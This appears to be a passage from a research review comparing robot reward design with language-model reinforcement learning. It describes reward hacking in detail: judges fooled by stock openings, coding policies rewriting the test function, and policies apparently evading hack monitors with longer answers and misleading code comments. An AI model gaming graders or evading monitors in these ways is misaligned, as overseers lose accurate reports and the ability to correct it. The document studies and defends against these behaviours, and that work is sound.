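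Using small language models could reduce the cost. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 64 times in each of two experiments. A developer could compare rubrics at that scale and use the best one to train a larger model. But models can respond very differently to the same reward, so the best rubric for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

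A stronger counter-argument is that a language model doesn't depend on one reward. If a robot's reward code has a fault, the fault affects every attempt the robot makes in training. A language model may train on thousands of questions, each with its own rubric, so mistakes in individual rubrics might partly cancel out.

Gupta and Joshi give a formula for how much random error a reward can tolerate. If a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, it reduces the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to

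J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With 20% errors in each direction, J is 0.6, so the model should still improve, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 wrong answers are rewarded more often than right ones.

In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned credit and correct ones did not. Although J was only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

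This protection applies to mistakes that vary from question to question. If nearly every rubric gives too much weight to what an answer includes, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, adding more rubrics won't cancel the mistake.

### What the policy knows before training

Robot controllers in these studies mostly start with random movements, whereas language models start with a lot of knowledge, and that knowledge can make a reward look better than it is.

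Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with deliberately uninformative or wrong rewards. For one reward, they ignored the answer completely and gave each attempt a 50% chance of earning 1 point. For another, they rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong answer. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved under every reward:

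| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen models' tendency to write their reasoning as Python programs, even though they couldn't run code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more.

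Switching to code more often can't explain the whole gain. If every answer had used code and the accuracy of such answers had stayed at 60.9%, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, roughly half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. The answers must also have improved in some other way, perhaps only in how the model presented them. Shao and colleagues note that the model is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raises its score considerably before any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that studies of this kind often compare trained models with weak baselines. They argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which is easy to try.

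Researchers still disagree about why chance rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to a limit in GRPO on how much one update can raise the probability of a token, a short piece of text. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. The limit has no effect on a token at 0.85, because it would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. In this explanation, chance rewards push probabilities up and down at random, but the limit biases the result toward what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) re-examines this explanation and, according to Gupta and Joshi, finds the bias too small to carry a learning signal.

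*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. Random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems.

Mao and colleagues did find gains from chance rewards on synthetic problems, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of general training and one saved soon after the start of a later stage with more task-focused material. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same recorded answers with the same chance rewards. When the later version had produced the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had produced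 them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The difference in gains must therefore come from the model being trained. Results also varied widely between runs, and one rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the best runs are not typical.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no evaluation in any run exceeded 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, which suggests that the instruction brought out skills the model already had.

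A controller that starts with random movements has no such skills, so rewarding it at random should leave it moving at random. This is an inference, but if it's right, a robot that learns to walk is good evidence that it learned something about walking from its reward. A higher score for a language model is weaker evidence that its rubric was sound. Someone judging from the robot results alone would underestimate the chance that a poor reward produces some improvement, and overestimate how much an improvement reveals about the reward.

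A language model's starting knowledge can also speed up reward hacking, because the model may already have a habit that triggers an exploit, whereas a robot has to stumble on one through its movements. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of arithmetic tasks in which the grader accepted any answer with a chosen feature, whether or not the answer was right. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the feature was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature brought.

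The best counter-argument is that these effects shrink on new tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards also rarely helped models outside the Qwen family in Shao and colleagues' experiments. However, 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model, which means that much of the evidence on language-model rewards comes from the family whose improvements are hardest to interpret. Comparing two rubrics on the same starting model is safer than reporting one rubric's gain, because both results include whatever the model would have gained anyway.

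### Access to the grader

A coding agent can sometimes edit its own tests, while a simulated robot can't, so results from robotics understate the risk of grader tampering. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports that two small models with permission to edit the test function tried to rewrite it from the first steps of training, although nothing in their prompts suggested it.

Developers can usually withdraw that permission. Wu and Tang note that restricting access is generally simpler than the method they propose, and they don't claim that their set-up is typical. A coding model that can't access the files is in much the same position as a robot.

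A judge is harder to isolate, because it has to read the policy's answer. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve answers consisting only of a colon or a stock opening. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, about 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A length check would catch that exploit, but probably not a fluent answer with an error the judge tends to miss.

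### Blind spots that judge and policy share

Reward code and a robot controller have little in common, so they're unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. But a language-model judge and the policy it scores may have learned the same errors from similar text. If both learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, the policy will recommend it and the judge will approve.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study which found that nine frontier judges together carry only about two effective votes. A standard formula shows what this means. If n judges make errors with an average correlation ρ between each pair, they're worth

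n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With n = 9, two effective votes correspond to a correlation of about 0.44. The study may have calculated its figure differently. If the same correlation applied to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, its three members would be worth about 1.6 independent judges, even though they come from three companies.

Other evidence also suggests that judges share weaknesses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, weak and strong judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also learned to fool the separate judge used as the reference standard. The policies' creative writing won 89.6% of comparisons on a public benchmark. Researchers who use a second model for evaluation could therefore mistake this kind of hacking for real improvement.

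These studies examine errors that judges share with one another, or that a policy learned to exploit. They don't isolate whether a judge favours a policy from its own model family. A direct test would train the same policy against two equally accurate judges, one from its family and one not, and have people grade the results.

The clearest evidence on shared mistakes comes from training a model with its own wrong answers as the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. Still, 9.8 points is a surprisingly small loss when every reference is wrong. It is consistent with Shao and colleagues' result, in which rewarding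 wrong answers produced a gain only 5 points smaller than rewarding correct ones. What the model already knew probably limited the damage in both cases.

The extreme case is a model that grades itself by majority vote, rewarding each attempt that matches its most common answer. At first, the rewards are more accurate than the majority answers. In one study, 92% of the rewards were correct, although only 37% of the majority answers were. Suppose three of ten attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the three but correctly gives the other seven nothing, so 70% of the rewards are correct.

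This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. If all ten attempts agree on the wrong answer, every reward is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

The robot results therefore make AI judges look better than they are, except in cases such as the nut and peg, where a vision-language model supplied the reward. That case is also the best counter-argument. The arm's policy was not a language model and shared none of Qwen3-VL-8B's blind spots, but it still learned to exploit the judge, so a judge's ordinary errors can do severe damage even when the model being trained doesn't share them. Shared blind spots may matter most during evaluation, because they make the damage harder to notice.

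### What exposes a bad reward for text?

A trial on a real track exposed DrEureka's dragging gait without relying on anyone's opinion. The nearest equivalent for text depends on the task.

The program Lean can check every logical step of a mathematical proof. It rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they sound, but it checks only the formal statement it receives. If someone mistranslated "for every even number" as "for some even number", a valid proof would still prove the wrong claim. Software faults can show up in use, though some take months to appear. The real test of medical advice would be what happens to patients, but that is slow to measure, and testing advice on patients is dangerous.

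Researchers therefore substitute a grader they trust more than the one used in training. In the arithmetic study with the "python" exploit, the researchers replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader every tenth step was enough to make a permanent stall temporary. Preventing complete collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit. The medical runs with rubrics lasted about 450 steps, so at that rate experts would have to mark every answer in 225 steps. A real trial of a robot, by contrast, can reveal a bad gait in seconds.

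This difference makes the robot record look too optimistic, but less so than DrEureka alone suggests, because most claims about machine-written robot rewards have never been tested on a physical robot. Eureka's comparison with human experts took place entirely in simulation, as did the humanoid and racing studies.

Language models that only answer questions also avoid a problem that robots face when they move from training to real use. A walking controller trains in simulation, and small errors in the simulated friction can make it fail on a real robot. A language model that trains on medical questions produces the same kind of text that it will later give to users, although the questions may be unrepresentative and the grader may be wrong. Experience with robots is therefore too pessimistic a guide to this part of training for such models. An agent that trains on generated websites and then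 has to use real ones faces much the same problem as the robot.

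## Which robot remedies work in language-model training?

To deal with bad rewards, robot researchers screen candidate rewards before full training, vary the simulator's physics, rewrite the reward after seeing what the robot learned from it, and tell the language model that writes the reward what the robot must not do. Similar methods now exist for training language models, but their developers mostly started from other ideas, such as earlier work on rubrics or neural networks. The pairings below are therefore analogies, and a method that helped a robot may still fail for text.

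### Attacking a rubric before training

EvoNav and the trajectory alignment coefficient both screen robot rewards on stored behaviour, which may not include what a policy will later discover. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to anticipate such discoveries by having a language model write answers that exploit a rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, builds on earlier rubric generators and does not draw on the robot work. Each round has four steps:

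1. An attacker reads the question and the rubric, writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with the answer.
2. A judge marks the answer against the rubric. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the marks, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
4. If so, a repair step rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact.

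The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. An answer with a wrong population would presumably still get full marks until another attack exposed it, because each repair closes one gap and a policy can make any number of false statements.

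Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics without training a model. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and measured how often the rubric scored that answer higher, counting ties as half. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote in one pass averaged 70.1% accuracy. The refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares strong answers, raised this to 74.0%, and RubricArmor raised it to 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible faults and didn't write a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark.

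They then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. The table gives length-corrected win rates against a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Policy | Before training | One-pass rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* rubrics | RubricArmor rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
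| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor did best in every row, but its lead over the other refinement method shrank to half a point for the strongest policy.

The length correction matters because longer answers were a symptom of reward hacking in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies. Yang and colleagues call their result indirect evidence of less hacking, which seems fair, since better final scores could also come from more informative rubrics. Their results on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, are mixed on this point. The 3-billion-parameter policy gained 2.7 points on completeness and only 0.4 on accuracy, which looks like the familiar bias toward including more. Qwen3-4B did not show this pattern, gaining 2.7 points on completeness and 3.2 on accuracy.

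The method requires several model calls for each question, but only once, before training. A more serious limitation is that the same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it wrongly classifies a treatment as safe, its attacks won't exploit that error and its quality judgments won't catch it.

### Repairing verifiers with weaker models

Verifiers can be attacked and repaired in a similar way. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked whether today's models could prepare verifiers for stronger models. They built on audits of existing benchmarks and research on supervising strong models with weak ones, so their work again resembles robot reward screening in structure but does not derive from it.

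The method first moves the verifier into a separate workspace and passes it only the files needed for scoring. An attacker model then looks for ways to earn full reward without doing the task, and another model repairs the verifier. The attacker can read the verifier's code, which partly makes up for its being weaker than the agents the verifier will eventually score.

Every repair also has to avoid penalizing honest work. A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't changed what the task requires, the system replays known legitimate solutions, and a fresh agent tries to solve the task from the original instructions. These checks address a problem in Zhang's generated Python tests, which often rejected acceptable programs.

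On three collections of agent tasks, repairing the verifiers made stronger agents much less successful at cheating but had little effect on how often they solved tasks honestly. Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than collecting attacks first and repairing once. Cheating remained possible on some tasks, especially for agents that could read the repaired verifier.

These tests measured what finished agents could do when asked to cheat. During reinforcement learning, a policy can make many more attempts and learn from each success, so a verifier that resists a few deliberate attacks might still fail over a long training run. But a policy usually doesn't attempt to cheat at the start of training.

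### Hiding part of the rubric

The closest counterpart to DrEureka's random variation of the simulator's physics is *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step. It adapts dropout, an older technique that switches off random units in a neural network during training to stop the network from relying on any one of them.

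Simulator randomisation changes the simulated world but keeps the reward, so it can prepare a robot for conditions that the original simulator lacked. Rubric Dropout changes the reward for the same question by hiding criteria, which can't add a requirement that the rubric never had.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the method hides five at one step. It must grade all the answers to one question at that step on the same five remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher by being graded on easier ones. The selection changes at the next step.

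The mathematics shows what this does to a shortcut. Let u be an answer's lead over the average for its group, before the training algorithm rescales it. If each criterion disappears with probability f,

E[u] = (1 − f) × u_full,

Var[u] = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where u_full is the lead under the full rubric, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and δₖ is the answer's mark on that criterion minus the group's average mark.

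Two answers might each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. For simplicity, δₖ is 1 for these criteria and 0 for the rest. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the single-criterion answer and 1 for the other. The single-criterion answer represents the shortcut, and the policy should learn it more slowly because its reward is less regular. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

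They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much per token, graded each model's answers to separate test questions. The table gives the average score from the stronger judge late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
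|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Hiding criteria nearly always helped, but the best share to hide varied. With 60% hidden, the largest policy's medical score was half a point lower than with the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, because the judge marks the whole rubric at once and the program then ignores the marks for the hidden criteria.

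However, the method only slowed the decline. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 200 whether or not criteria were hidden. By step 600, it had lost 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 with half of the criteria hidden. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better policy than training to step 600 with half of the criteria hidden.

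A developer can't find that peak from the training reward. In the medical runs of the same model, the reward on the full rubric late in training averaged 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with half of the criteria hidden, even though the stronger judge's scores differed between the two. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap might identify the peak without a stronger judge, but these experiments did not include it.

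Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. A second version, Block Dropout, groups similar criteria and hides each group together, so the whole requirement is hidden half of the time. This version improved the stronger judge's score further in both subjects and at all three sizes.

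Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers. The late medical score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the full rubric. Criteria that separate answers well may include ones the policy is starting to exploit. With one run per condition, though, differences of a point or two could be chance.

### Rewriting the reward during a run

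Eureka rewrites its reward between training runs and starts each policy from scratch. A few language-model methods also adapt the reward to observed behaviour, but they revise the rubric during a single run. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues compare the policy's answers with reference answers during training and derive new criteria from the differences. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both the policy and the rubric generator in each training step, and *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics that evolve.

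Restarting training from scratch discards whatever the policy learned from the old reward. If a humanoid has learned to throw its package, the next policy doesn't inherit the habit, because it starts with random movements. Restarting also makes rewards comparable, because each one trains an untrained policy. However, each restart requires another full training run.

Changing the reward during a run avoids that drawback, but the policy keeps the behaviour it has already learned. If training has made an exploit very common, the new reward may have little effect, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. Suppose a new criterion penalises an exploit that now appears in 99% of answers. A group of eight contains at least one answer without the exploit only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). If 20% of answers were still free of the exploit, the figure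 would be 83%. This calculation is an illustration, but it suggests revising a rubric early.

Revising the rubric also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the average score falls from 80% to 60% after a revision, the policy may have got worse, or the rubric may have become stricter. To find out, the developer has to score old and new answers against the same rubric, and even that comparison measures only how well the answers meet that rubric.

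Robot researchers have also tried a compromise between restarting training and continuing from the latest policy. Lee and colleagues' RDA rewrites the reward between rounds but starts each round from the previous round's best policy, which gave a small improvement on its own. A language-model developer could similarly return to a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common and continue from there with the new rubric. That would take less training than restarting and remove more of the exploit than continuing from the latest checkpoint, provided that the developer can tell when the exploit began.

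Revising a rubric during training and repairing it beforehand have complementary weaknesses. Revision during training responds only to behaviour the policy has already produced, as Yang and colleagues point out in arguing for RubricArmor. An attacker can search for faults before training, but it may produce exploits that the policy would never find and miss ones that it would. Using both seems sensible, since a repaired rubric can still be revised during training.

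### Adding prohibitions

DrEureka's safety instruction worked by changing the reward code that GPT-4 wrote. The closest language-model method is in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions and adds to its rubrics a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. These criteria also change the reward, whereas METR's request that o3 not cheat did not.

A policy can still earn a higher total score by breaking a prohibition if the same behaviour satisfies enough other criteria, as with the aspirin penalty in the earlier example. A larger weight on the prohibition would remove the advantage in one such case, but multiplying the total by zero for a serious violation would remove it in all of them.

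If a judge wrongly flags a violation, multiplication removes the whole reward. Li and colleagues report that judges grade negative criteria poorly, so it makes sense to test the judge on each prohibition before adding it.

A fixed list also covers only failures that somebody has already seen. Yang and colleagues cite the effort of writing such criteria as one reason to hide existing ones instead. But writing criteria and hiding them solve different problems, because hiding a rubric's criteria doesn't make it penalise failures it doesn't mention.

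### Detecting hacks in both fields

Another remedy is to detect reward exploitation after it starts and then intervene. Shihab and colleagues built six detectors for reinforcement-learning systems, including ones that play Atari games and control simulated walkers. One detector computes the ratio of the training reward to a separate measure of the true objective and compares it with the ratio in normal episodes. In a boat race, for example, a boat that circles to collect checkpoints keeps earning reward without making progress, so the ratio rises. Others flag impossible scores, sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions.

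Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes for comparison. The detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes the experts considered hacking, and 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct. Running the detectors added less than 5% to computation. In controlled experiments, countermeasures reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. Shihab and colleagues found this trade-off harder to manage in simulated applications, partly because policies adapted to the detectors.

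*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), a revision of this work, extends it to language models and treats the gaming of a reward function and the gaming of a language model's evaluator as one problem. This makes it the closest thing to a detection method shared by the two fields, but its accuracy on games and simulated bodies may not carry over to text, because two of the six original detectors compare the training reward with the true objective. A simulator can measure the true objective at every step, while an open-ended answer has to be scored by people or another judge.

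### Penalising detected hacks

One benchmark of training interventions tests the effect of using a detector to change a language model's reward. In it, Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let a submitted program replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this flaw 0.09% of the time. After 200 training steps, it successfully exploited the flaw in about 79% of attempts at new problems. Each run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, which limited each intervention to three runs.

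Researchers compared two ways to handle a suspected hack. One is a penalty, which subtracts as much reward as a correct solution earns. The other is screening, which removes the answer from the update so that the policy learns nothing from it. They combined each method with several monitors, some realistic and some artificially accurate or inaccurate.

With a perfect monitor, which used the full set of correct tests, hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Some hacking remained under screening because the policy kept trying to replace the test function even in correct answers. Screening left those answers in the update, and the habit sometimes led to real hacks.

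Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results:

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Outcome with a penalty | Outcome with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | About 80% with the penalty | No run learned to hack | One run of three learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | Hacking stayed low, but coding suffered | Two runs of three learned to hack, and coding suffered |

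Another monitor gave the correct verdict 90% of the time and a deliberately reversed one otherwise. With a penalty, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs. The probe did better despite being less accurate, so the kind of error matters as well as the amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised many false alarms but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, which was enough for a penalty to discourage them. The false alarms also penalized programs that didn't hack, which probably explains the loss in coding ability.

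Simple arithmetic shows why it is important to catch most hacks. If a passing program earns 1 point and the penalty for a detected hack is 1 point, a hack that always passes earns 1 − r on average, where r is the share of hacks the monitor catches. Honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time earn 0.2 on average, ignoring false alarms. At r = 0.9 the hack earns 0.1, less than honest attempts do. At r = 0.7 it earns 0.3, so training will favour it.

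The policy can also lower r by learning to evade the monitor. In runs where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training, while it changed little in the other runs. In one run against the judge, the answers grew far longer than usual, and more hacks went undetected because the judge was less accurate on long answers. In a run against the probe, the policy appeared to add more unnecessary comments and misleading explanations to its code, although this evidence came from another language model's summary of the answers.

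There were only a few runs, and falling accuracy doesn't prove that the policy learned to evade the monitor. But the cases fit the pattern seen with judges such as Qwen3-VL-8B in the nut-fitting task. Once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the monitor is part of the grader, and the policy can exploit its mistakes like any other grading errors.

The benchmark also included inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. It gave modest and very uneven protection against hacking at test time. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. Anthropic's aim was to stop hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour. The benchmark did not measure that spread, so its results do not contradict Anthropic's.

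### Where an independent measure is still necessary

Eureka used its fitness function F both to find bad rewards and to show that the final policy was good. The language-model methods find faults in different ways. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Source of information about faults | Likely result if that source is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | A model's verdict on answers written to exploit the rubric | The rubric gains a bad criterion or keeps a gap |
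| Verifier hardening | Successful attacks, with legitimate solutions as a check | The verifier stays exploitable or rejects honest work |
| Rubric Dropout | None | None, but omitted requirements stay omitted |
| Online rubric elicitation | Reference answers | The policy learns the faults of the references |
| Fixed prohibitions | Failures that people already know | New failures go unpunished |
| Penalties for detected hacks | A monitor | The policy learns to evade the monitor |

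Only Rubric Dropout can run without any outside information about quality, but detecting that scores peaked and then fell still required the stronger judge. The penalty depends most on an independent measure, because it uses the monitor's verdict on every answer, which puts the monitor under the same optimization pressure as the original reward.

Hidden tests can often provide such a measure for programming tasks, and a database check can provide one for generated websites, as in the verified web environments. Either check may miss something the user wanted. For medical advice or an essay, the usual substitute is a stronger judge, which may share the policy's mistakes.

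Deciding when to stop training takes far fewer judgments than supplying the reward. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, checking every 20 steps was enough to show the decline. By contrast, the perfect grader in the arithmetic study with the "python" exploit had to supply the reward far more often than that to prevent collapse. Experts who are too expensive to supply the reward may therefore still be affordable for choosing a checkpoint, as long as the developer doesn't then use their scores to tune the rubric.
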